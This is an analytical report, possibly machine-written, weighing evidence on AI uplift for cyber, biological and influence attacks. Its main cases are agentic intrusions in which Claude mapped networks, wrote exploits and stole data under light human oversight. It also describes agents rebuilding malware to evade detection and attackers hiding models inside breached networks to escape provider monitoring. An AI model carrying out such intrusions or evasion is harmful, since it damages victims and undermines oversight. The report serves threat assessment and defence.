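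Peppin and colleagues make a parallel argument about biology in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The study with the strongest warning about wider access had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's of 100 had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from adding a chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish full details. All four studies were about information and planning, which are early steps toward an attack. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study linking better information to success at the later steps.

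Nobody had shown that better information made a successful attack more likely, or measured how well the later steps would stop a well-informed actor, so the missing evidence supported neither side. Peppin and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible to read their findings as a dismissal of future risk. Laboratory trials have since begun to test the connection between information and success directly.

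### Six kinds of limit

"Elsewhere" covers at least six different kinds of limit, and AI does not affect them all equally.

| Limit | What holds the actor back | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Getting the attack to its target | Filters block the emails; hardly anyone sees the posts |
| Infrastructure | Having the equipment and services to operate | Too few hijacked machines or web addresses; no working laboratory |
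| Access | Getting into or obtaining something that other people control | No foothold in the network; no way to obtain restricted materials |
| Operational security | Avoiding detection, identification and arrest | A security team notices the intrusion; a platform connects the accounts |
| Payoff | Turning a successful attack into money or some other goal | Nobody buys the stolen data; banks freeze the stolen money |
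| Intent | Wanting to attack, or to attack on a larger scale | A government fears retaliation; a gang avoids hospitals |

Delivery, infrastructure and access often depend on things a chatbot cannot supply as text, such as a laboratory or a real audience. A lack of payoff or intent can stop an attack even when the actor is able to carry it out. An analysis that looks only at technical stages will tend to miss these last two limits.

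Payoff matters a great deal in ordinary cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found little evidence that AI had lowered the skill barrier in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Less skilled criminals got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did the job. Coding is also a fairly marginal skill in this economy, where success depends more on the boring work of administration, looking after customers and cashing out, which police and payment companies try to make harder. Criminals also compete for hijacked machines, hosting and customers, so the market can become saturated.

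The study by Hughes and colleagues is probably the best evidence that the limit on harm lies elsewhere, because it concerns what criminals actually do with AI. However, it dates from March 2026 and does not cover governments or serious organised crime. Hughes and colleagues also found that AI was most disruptive in logistics and automation, such as running large numbers of fake accounts. If dull logistical work is what limits a criminal business, AI may be quite good at easing that limit.

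Intent is hard to observe, but it may matter most for governments. One of the experts consulted by Golden Gate Institute for AI said that state attackers can already strike infrastructure at little cost without AI, and that they are usually limited by intelligence about the target. Another described a "glass house" effect, in which no country wants to attack because every country is vulnerable. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, although it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This restraint is least reliable in wartime, or if AI gives serious capabilities to small groups with little to lose.

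### Idle capacity, bought help and moving limits

People who expect faster preparation to cause more harm can accept most of this but disagree about what currently limits harm. A group with servers, stolen passwords and a money launderer but too few programmers could run more live operations if it could prepare them faster. The Golden Gate Institute model allows for this, since preparation would be the group's rate-limiting step.

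Recent evidence is mixed on whether attackers have idle capacity. In early November 2026, technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, which British officials took as a sign that AI was transforming the discovery of flaws. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. If attackers had been idle for lack of flaws to exploit, attacks should have risen quickly. However, attackers may not have caught up yet, or companies may have been fixing the flaws before anyone could use them.

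An actor can also buy a way past a bottleneck. Hughes and colleagues describe a mature market in which some groups specialise in breaking into systems and others rent out botnets. But this market weakens the case for AI uplift, because anyone who can cheaply buy a finished tool gains less from a model that writes one. Some things are hard to buy at any price, such as years of laboratory practice or an accomplice who will never talk to the police.

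Relieving one bottleneck moves the limit to another, which sceptics can use to explain why a single advance so often disappoints. But each move leaves the attacker somewhat better off, and general-purpose AI keeps improving at many steps at once. Golden Gate Institute for AI expects a large effect when several capabilities together cover all the rate-limiting steps. If so, the number of attacks might stay nearly flat through years of AI progress and then jump when AI becomes good enough at the last of those steps. Flat numbers, like those for phishing in 2023, are therefore weak evidence about what will happen later.

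### Defenders who do not adapt

Thermostatic effects only work if somebody responds, and AI only helps defenders who use it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, doubt that most companies will do so in time. They worry about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. Many such companies have got by because nobody attacked them. Murphy and Stone think attackers have always had too few skilled people to get to every weak target.

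This seems to conflict with the account of ransomware groups running out of victims in a couple of weeks. Both could be true, since a group can run out of companies that a particular exploit works on even though weak companies in general are plentiful. If AI lets attackers produce exploits faster, the quiet periods between waves of attacks will get shorter.

Murphy and Stone have good evidence that many defenders are slow. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. They also recount the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Intruders got in through that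 application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither.

Before it was breached, Equifax had a dedicated security team, a warning from the government and an available fix, so better AI for writing fixes would not have helped. Murphy and Stone point out that software makers already fix nearly all the flaws that Google's Project Zero research team reports to them before its deadline for publishing the details. The delay comes afterwards, when customers have to install the fix without breaking anything else. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly argues that AI can reduce the number of exploitable weaknesses only if defenders turn discoveries into repairs. Defence therefore has its own bottlenecks, and an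 AI that finds flaws faster may help attackers more because they have less to do after finding one.

AI may also weaken deterrence. Investigators often identify attackers from human habits, such as the hours they work and the code they reuse, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide many of these traces. If attackers think they are less likely to be caught, fear of arrest will restrain fewer of them. This part of the argument is a prediction, and Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually.

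The NCSC is more optimistic about defence in the long run. Martin reports that it expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", since they control their own systems and can change them, but only if they invest. In the short term, one of its senior technologists expects AI to help attackers more. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the agency reported in late November 2026 is consistent with both views. According to Martin, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, so the need to avoid detection still limited attackers where someone was monitoring the systems. Many trailing-edge companies, however, have no software to detect intrusions.

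A wave of attacks would probably push these companies to improve eventually. But Murphy and Stone expect most companies to start only after serious damage, when they would all be competing for the same few security specialists. Modernising old systems can also take years.

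## The case that AI agents are erasing the division

A third view is that AI agents are increasingly able to run live operations themselves. People who expect easier preparation to cause more harm and people who think the limit lies elsewhere mostly assume that humans do this work. A chatbot can write a program that searches a network, but a person has to run it, read the output and decide what to do next. An AI agent can do all of that, so the same system can prepare an operation and carry it out. An assessment that treats the need for people in live work as a fixed limit will underestimate what the actor can do.

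In the first example, if agents cut both the 60 days of preparation and the 40 days of live work by 90%, the total would fall from 100 days to 10, compared with 46 if only preparation got faster. Agents would also let a group with staff for only 25 live operations a month run more without recruiting anyone.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known evidence for this view is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

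Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People mostly made decisions at a few important points.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | When to move on to breaking in |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and used it | Whether to go ahead |
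| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what they opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole campaign | Nothing reported |

These decisions were quick. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. An operator who gives ten minutes to each four-hour task could in principle supervise 24 at once. The real number would be lower, because tasks finish at irregular times and some results need careful checking. Even so, a group with this system needs far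 fewer skilled people for live work.

The campaign also moved much of the preparation into the live operation. Intruders usually build their malicious programs before any contact with the target, but Claude wrote its attack code after scanning the target's systems, and tested it against them.

### Orchestration as a form of uplift

GTG-1002 did little that was new at any single step, and it relied mostly on publicly available security software. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, argues that the group's distinctive feature was orchestration, the linking of stages without a human between them. The paper compares GTG-1002 with the rest of the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar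 number and several low-risk actors used more.

A count of techniques doesn't measure how long an intrusion takes or how much of a person's time it requires. Suppose a hypothetical intrusion consists of 30 tasks, each of which takes software five minutes. If a person spends half an hour after each task reading the output and choosing the next one, the intrusion takes 17.5 hours, including 15 hours of the person's time. If an agent links the tasks and the person makes only three ten-minute decisions, it takes three hours, including half an hour of the person's time. Both intrusions use the same techniques, but the second is almost six times as fast, and the same person could supervise 30 times as many like it.

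The example assumes that the agent chooses the next task about as well as the person would. If the agent often follows false leads, the person will spend much of the saved time checking its work.

For an experienced group, this is throughput uplift. It could be capability uplift for someone who can follow instructions at each step but would not know which step comes next. GTG-1002 is evidence only of throughput uplift, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now run similar attacks was a prediction.

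Guru and colleagues complained in June 2026 that ATT&CK had no entry for orchestration. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the ATT&CK page on GTG-1002, lists techniques such as scanning and account discovery, but none for linking them together. Even if one of the AI-related entries MITRE added in October covers orchestration, listing it would show only that an actor used it. Its effect depends on how many stages the agent linked and how often a person had to step in.

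### What the maximum score measures

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 in Anthropic's risk-scoring system, and Guru and colleagues attribute this to GTG-1002's orchestration. The system gives up to 35 points for the threat the actor poses (intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection), up to 35 for what the model can contribute and how far the interface allows automation, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact.

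An actor needs full marks in all three categories to reach 100, so orchestration cannot be the whole explanation. A skilled state group that broke into government agencies would have scored highly in two of the categories even without it. The third category awards points for automation, so Guru and colleagues' use of the score as evidence is partly circular. But about 80% of the accounts used the same agentic coding product, so those points alone do not explain why GTG-1002 stood out.

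The score also does not measure uplift, because it has no baseline. Guru and colleagues add its three parts together instead of multiplying them, so that an account can still get attention when one part is missing or unclear. If they multiplied, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. The score helps defenders decide which cases to worry about, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

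### How autonomous the campaign was

Outside experts disagree about how much difference Claude made. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen describes the campaign as "a hybrid model" and doubts the 90% figure. She thinks existing software and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thinks many of the details are plausible but probably overstated, and points out that state groups have automated parts of their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, calls the attacks trivial but thinks their largely self-driven orchestration is new and frightening.

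Mitrokotsa's objection is the most relevant to uplift because its baseline is ordinary scripts. If scripts could have done most of the same work, Claude added little. The best reply is that scripts follow steps written in advance, whereas Guru and colleagues report that Claude adapted to systems the operators had not anticipated. That would be a real difference, but its size is unknown because Anthropic did not compare the campaign with one that used scripts.

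The 80% to 90% figure also depends on what counts as work. Anthropic based it on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. Software may make thousands of attempts where an experienced person would make a few well-chosen ones, so measuring activity can exaggerate the AI's contribution. People also had to build the system that directed Claude. In that respect, the group moved human effort from the live operation into preparation, which makes preparation more important.

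Claude also made mistakes that a human team would have been less likely to make. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the obstacle is probably smaller now.

Its two accounts of the last step differ slightly. In the 2025 report's example, Claude downloads the data and a person approves what the group will take. The 2026 analysis describes the final extraction as human-directed. Both can be true if a person gave the order and Claude carried it out, but people have a larger part in the later version of the step that achieved the campaign's purpose. This weakens the claim that AI ran the operation from end to end. It gives less support to the idea that people limit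 the pace of live work, since the decision took minutes.

A more basic criticism is that outsiders could check very little of this. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes security specialists who complained that the report gave defenders no technical indicators for finding the same attackers. When the report came out, SC Media noted that such disclosures usually come with statements from governments or victims, or with independent analysis. According to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Anthropic had not explained how it linked the hackers to the Chinese government, and the Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement.

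Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in how governments regulate AI, but so did Meta, and the accusation doesn't show which parts of the report are wrong. Guru and colleagues have since published more technical detail, but they work for Anthropic, and MITRE's page closely follows the company's account, so neither source provides independent confirmation.

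### What one campaign can establish

If Anthropic's account is broadly right, the campaign shows that a group could hand over much of the live work to a model, but not that doing so made the group more successful. The campaign produced a handful of intrusions among about 30 targets, and a human team might have managed more or fewer.

Automation also weakened the group's operational security. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the developer of a commercial model can monitor operations run through it. Attackers have begun to avoid this monitoring. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google found hackers installing open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into, out of sight of commercial providers.

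Later cases make it less likely that GTG-1002 was a one-off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the same way of operating had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes "machine-speed intrusions" run with agents. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group used agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and, when they had, to rebuild it to evade detection. This made preparation and live work a continuous loop.

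People still chose the targets and reviewed the results in these later cases. Anthropic cautions that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", since a human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. Autonomy makes operations cheaper and lets a group run more of them, but the damage from each still depends on what the intruders reach and what they do with it. An agent could therefore remove the shortage of skilled operators, but payoff and intent would still limit attacks.

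### Where the argument stops

The argument applies best to cyberattacks because an agent can do nearly all the work through a computer. In biology, an agent can search the literature, use it to design a study, and later analyse the results, but somebody has to do the experiment in between. Where bench work takes most of the time, faster desk work saves little time, although an agent could save much more if its designs led to fewer failed experiments.

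Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons development, though it does not assert that they intended harm. Claude helped with planning, data analysis and writing, and in one case drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, partly because its safeguards had restricted the researcher to weaker models. The users were working scientists, and any live experiments still had to be done in laboratories. Laboratory equipment that takes instructions directly from an agent would weaken this limit, although someone would still have to supply and maintain it.

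Influence operations are closer to cyberattacks, since an agent can write posts, publish them and answer replies. A fraud case suggests how large such operations could be. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of dating apps, talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The company behind the apps hired people for what the model could not do, such as live video calls. Actors have also used live conversation for political purposes, in one case cloning a real activist's account to talk to his contacts inside Iran.

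However, people on a dating app have already signed up to talk to someone, and the activist's contacts already trusted him, whereas most influence operations first have to win the attention of strangers. Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the operations with the widest reach used state media outlets that already had an audience. Those results may understate what agents can do, because Anthropic shut down several of the operations before they could build a following.

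## Cyberattacks: where recorded misuse of AI occurs

GTG-1002 and the agent cases that followed it show that some attackers use AI in live operations, but Anthropic wrote about them because they were unusual. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, which Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, give a better idea of how common such use is. Far more of these accounts used Claude to prepare attacks than to move around inside a victim's network.

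### What the accounts used Claude for

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, Guru and colleagues summarised what the user had done, identified the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

Capability development, mostly writing malware, appeared in 574 accounts (69%). Lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others in the same network, appeared in 54 (6.5%). These percentages are shares of accounts, and the later stages of an attack make up much smaller shares of observations.

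| Activity | Share of accounts | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences | 84.4% | More than 8.7% |
| Capability development | 69% | Not reported |
| Gaining more control over a system, or damaging it | 22.5% | 5.2% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% | 0.7% |

More than a fifth of the accounts used AI to gain control of systems or damage them. Such live use is still a minority practice, but the 0.7% alone understates how often attackers use AI after breaking in.

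Neither kind of share measures how much work the AI did. The median of 16 techniques per account is close to the average of 17 observations per account, so an observation probably records only that an account used a technique, not how often. If so, a user who asked for one short script counts the same as one who ran an agent for a week.

The ATT&CK labels don't cleanly separate preparation from live operations either, because they describe what a technique is for, not when the AI helped with it. For example, 55.9% of the accounts used Claude for collecting data from a local system. Some of those users may have been inside a victim's computer at the time, and others may have been writing a program to use weeks later.

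### What the record leaves out

Anthropic saw 6.5% of accounts using Claude for lateral movement, but the share of attackers who use any AI for it could be higher or lower.

If Anthropic bans someone for writing malware, the account's record ends before it can show what that person did with the malware. The attacker may also have done the live work with another company's model, an open-source model or ordinary hacking software, none of which Anthropic can see. A group that uses separate accounts for separate jobs could add several accounts to the sample, only one of which contains any live work.

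Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, which could push the figure in the other direction. An agent working inside a network leaves a lot of detail and tends to attract investigators, so the study may have included a larger share of live users than of people who asked for one piece of code.

Lateral movement is only possible once an attacker is inside a network, and nobody knows how many of these users got that far. If only 83 of the 832 did, the 54 who used Claude to spread further would be about two-thirds of them, and AI help at that stage would be normal. If 500 got in, those 54 would be about 11%.

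The high figure for malware also has more than one possible explanation. It is consistent with the DeepMind survey, in which experts named weaponization as a bottleneck more often than any other phase, so attackers may be asking for help where they most need it. But they may ask for code simply because models are good at writing it, or because people who already program are the most likely to try an AI coding tool. The frequency of AI use at a stage is therefore a poor measure of how much that stage was holding attackers back.

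### Whether live use marks dangerous attackers

Guru and colleagues argue that the few people who use AI during live operations are the ones to worry about. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Lateral movement predicted the score far better than any other technique did.

This score, which was 100 for GTG-1002, has separate points for threat, the model's contribution and impact. Claude grades the actor's skill, which counts towards the threat points, from their prompts and tool use. The 30 impact points combine ratings from Anthropic's safety classifiers (automated filters) with investigators' judgement of the consequences.

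Live use probably raises the score directly. An attacker who uses Claude to move through a network has usually already broken into it, so investigators have good reason to give that account more impact points than one that only wrote malware. The gap is about ten points, and an extra third of the available impact points would account for all of it. Guru and colleagues also list lateral movement among the activities with "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that weight feeds into the score, the finding partly reflects how Anthropic built the score.

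In a test for one kind of circularity, removing technical skill from the score barely changed the order of the accounts. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.96, where 1 would mean no change, and the top six accounts kept their places. This is good evidence that the skill rating does not drive the ranking. But the test does not address the problem with live use, which can still raise the score through impact. A better test would compare live users with everyone else on an outcome outside the score, such as whether a victim confirmed a breach.

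Even so, the finding may well be true, because someone inside a network can do damage now, while someone writing malware may never use it. But that is equally true of attackers without AI, so a high score for live users is weak evidence about how much AI contributed.

Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, and Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that people no longer need much skill to be dangerous. The selection of accounts could also produce a weak correlation. Users who were neither skilled nor harmful were less likely to attract an investigation or to leave enough detail for the study. Leaving them out removes many cases of low skill and low harm, which weakens the correlation among the remaining accounts.

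### The change between half-years

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see a drift from preparation towards live operations. Occurrences of capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while account discovery (finding out what user accounts a system has) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration (the removal of data by software) rose by 6.2%.

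If so, the shift in techniques is small. As an invented example, suppose capability development occurred 300 times in the first half and account discovery 100 times. After the reported changes, the counts would be 264 and 109, and capability development would still be more than twice as common. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and found that the concentration on early stages was stable over the year.

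The rise in risk scores is much larger, so something besides the change in techniques probably caused most of it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better models may have too, since the score depends partly on what the model can contribute. The same person making the same request could score higher in early 2026 than in early 2025 because Claude had become more useful. That would be a real increase in risk without any change in what attackers do.

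### Speed, scale and depth

The study stops in March 2026. In September, Anthropic published detailed accounts of operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and in most of the cyber cases agents carried out or coordinated the attack. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and cautions that they "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show that live use had spread from a small minority of attackers to most of them.

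Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Anthropic could not observe the same attackers working without AI, so it compares the speed, scale and depth of each operation with its own view of what such operations used to require.

Several of the attacks were fast. One attacker went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work, at a rate of about one set a minute. Nobody could keep up that pace by hand, but an ordinary script could, once somebody had worked out what to copy. The agents' main contribution was probably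 working that out, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how long it would have taken a skilled person.

The best example of scale and depth is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone. They tracked 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. They then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older breaches and built a search engine where people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name. Stolen data often does little harm until somebody organises it, so in this case AI helped the hacktivist exploit the data as well as steal it.

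| Operation | Targets | Known successes | What the attackers took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least eight organisations, and a separate breach of a North African government authority | Diplomatic and government email, drone software, more than 300,000 identity records |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No total given | Several companies, including an airline and software providers | More than a terabyte from one company; data on about 200 customers of another |
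| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | At least three | Student data and citizens' contact details |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | At least one AI company, before the wider campaign | Keys to several companies' AI models |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations | At least 14 | Party member and donor records, a 15,000-message mailbox |

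The hacktivist is known to have succeeded against at least a third of their targets, and the Chinese-speaking group against at least 6%. These rates are not comparable, because a "target" might be an organisation that an agent scanned once or one that the attackers worked on for weeks. An uplift estimate would also need a success rate for similar attackers without AI, and there is none.

The Chinese-speaking group seems to have got further with preparation than with live operations. Its agents surveyed government networks in several regions, and one research workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Its operators limited their hands-on work to victims in China, though the group also took records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The group may have had too few operators to follow up everything the agents found, or the operators may have been wary of attacking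 foreign governments directly.

Lack of access still stopped some attackers. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, and every one failed. Using AI also did not prevent careless mistakes. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates left a server's address and several access credentials exposed.

The attackers in Anthropic's cases had some relevant training or experience, so the cases support a narrower claim than its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one member had interned at a security company. The Russian-speaking criminal had a history of breaking into booking and financial platforms. These people sit in the middle of the S-shaped curve described earlier, where modest help makes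 the most difference. A comparable campaign run by a complete novice would be much stronger evidence of capability uplift.

### What the damage was

Most of Anthropic's evidence of damage is the amount of data stolen, which is a poor guide to harm. Stealing one mailbox that identifies a government's informants could do more harm than stealing a terabyte of old log files. The Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, but a demand for money doesn't show that anyone paid.

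Some of the clearest dollar figures concern attackers who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the companies' expense. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that total charges reached $1 million in the most serious cases.

This kind of theft also affects how much AI can help with everything else. The hacktivist Anthropic described ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen keys. An attacker with stolen keys pays nothing for the model, so its price doesn't limit the attacks. The attacker also gains some operational security, because the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner.

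### More targets worth attacking

The earlier argument that cheaper exploits would open up new targets also applies to whole attacks. Anthropic points out that agents reduce the labour and skill each attack takes but leave the likely payoff about the same. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, compares hacking before agents to bank robbery, in which robbers go where the money is. When an attack takes very little work, it can be worthwhile to attack targets with less money too.

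In an invented example, a criminal group can choose among 400 companies to attack. After allowing for failed attempts, 50 of them would bring in an average of $20,000 each, and the other 350 between $1,000 and $5,000 each, with an average of $2,000. If an attack costs $5,000, only the 50 are worth attacking, but if AI cuts the cost to $1,000, all 400 are.

The group then attacks eight times as many companies, while its income rises from $1 million to $1.7 million. Counting victims would therefore exaggerate the growth in criminals' income. It might not exaggerate the growth in harm, because a week without working computers can cost a small company far more than the attacker gains.

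The example assumes that the group can manage 400 attacks. It would have to negotiate with many more victims and move many more small payments. It would also attract more police attention, one of the thermostatic effects that could hold the number down. If each small victim took as much of the group's time as a large one, most of the 350 would still not be worthwhile.

Anthropic's cases are a weak test of the claim. An airline or a defence ministry would have been an attractive target long before AI. The software provider's 200 customers may include companies that nobody would have attacked individually, but the attackers reached them all through a single intrusion, which is an old tactic. The hacktivist case is better evidence, because one person working by hand would probably have managed far fewer than 42 targets. A proper test would track whether attackers shift towards smaller victims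 over several years.

### Agents in live intrusions

Google sees a different part of the recorded misuse than Anthropic does, because it investigates break-ins as well as misuse of its own models. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving beyond simple prompts to systems of several agents. In May, Google had already described a transition to "industrial-scale" use of AI.

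The main case is an operation by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe it was the first to run without a person involved at any stage of the intrusion. The hackers' system automated everything from vulnerability research to breaking in. If that is right, it went further than GTG-1002, whose operators approved the important steps.

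People still had to build and configure the system. Data on its server also pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors, so somebody may well have chosen those sectors. The same data is evidence that at least some intrusions succeeded, but Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system successfully attacked. Google's other examples include activity against an American aerospace organisation and scans for weaknesses at organisations across Asia, though a scan is at most an attempted attack.

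Google's evidence shows that counting attempts can be misleading. After software makers fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Counting them all would have greatly overstated the increase in working exploits.

A more useful figure is the number of zero-days that attackers have used. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This suggests that easier discovery of flaws is starting to affect victims. But the rise covers only one month, and the count includes attackers who did not use AI. The figure also measures flaws, not victims, so a zero-day that a spy uses once counts as much as one that a criminal uses against a thousand companies.

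An attack's speed is easier to document than its success. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September research in which attackers broke into a cloud system and used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. The attackers planned and built the campaign after their first intrusion, so not all of the preparation came before the attack, as it used to. With so little time between the stages, defenders have less chance to notice the preparation before the theft begins.

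Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that most attackers still target known, unfixed flaws, but now do so faster and on a larger scale. This fits the zero-day figures, because even 22 zero-days in a month are few compared with the number of old flaws that remain open.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC reached a similar view from the incidents that organisations report to it. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the rise extends across sectors and that attackers are increasingly delegating work to machines.

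The weaknesses were familiar, and the agency judged that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it did describe throughput uplift. According to Martin, it credited the agents' software with "an uplift in capability" because agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run.

Enough throughput can still produce results that an attacker could not get before. The agency's example is a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes. A person could also have found it, but few would have searched long enough. An organisation that relied on nobody looking is now exposed, even though the attacker has learned no new technique.

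AI-assisted attacks can also increase without any increase in total attacks. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks a month, 100 of them with agents. If the people behind another 300 switch to agents and nothing else changes, AI-assisted attacks quadruple while the total stays at 1,000. There is no published total to compare with the agency's finding. Such switching might help explain why Martin reported, only three weeks earlier, that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Or the agency may have needed several weeks of incident reports before the increase became clear.

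Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks succeeded, either causing downtime or giving attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people. One of the publicly available attack frameworks that the agency named was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October 2026, so familiar weaknesses can be enough to breach a major institution. But a foothold is an early stage of an attack, and it is unknown how many led to theft or serious disruption.

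Google and the NCSC both found that the agents leave obvious traces, which makes it harder to compare recorded attacks over time. Defenders notice noisy attacks more often than quiet ones, so part of the recorded rise may come from attackers becoming easier to detect. The NCSC warns that future attack software may be designed to be stealthier. If so, recorded attacks could fall while successful ones rise.

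## Cyberattacks: what experiments and risk models measure

Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts, with no comparison group working without AI. Human uplift studies have such a group, but they are less realistic because researchers have to use practice networks instead of real companies' networks. Researchers also use risk models to try to estimate expected damage from test results.

### Novices with chatbots

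The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half did not. Participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges included three attack chains that participants had to complete from end to end.

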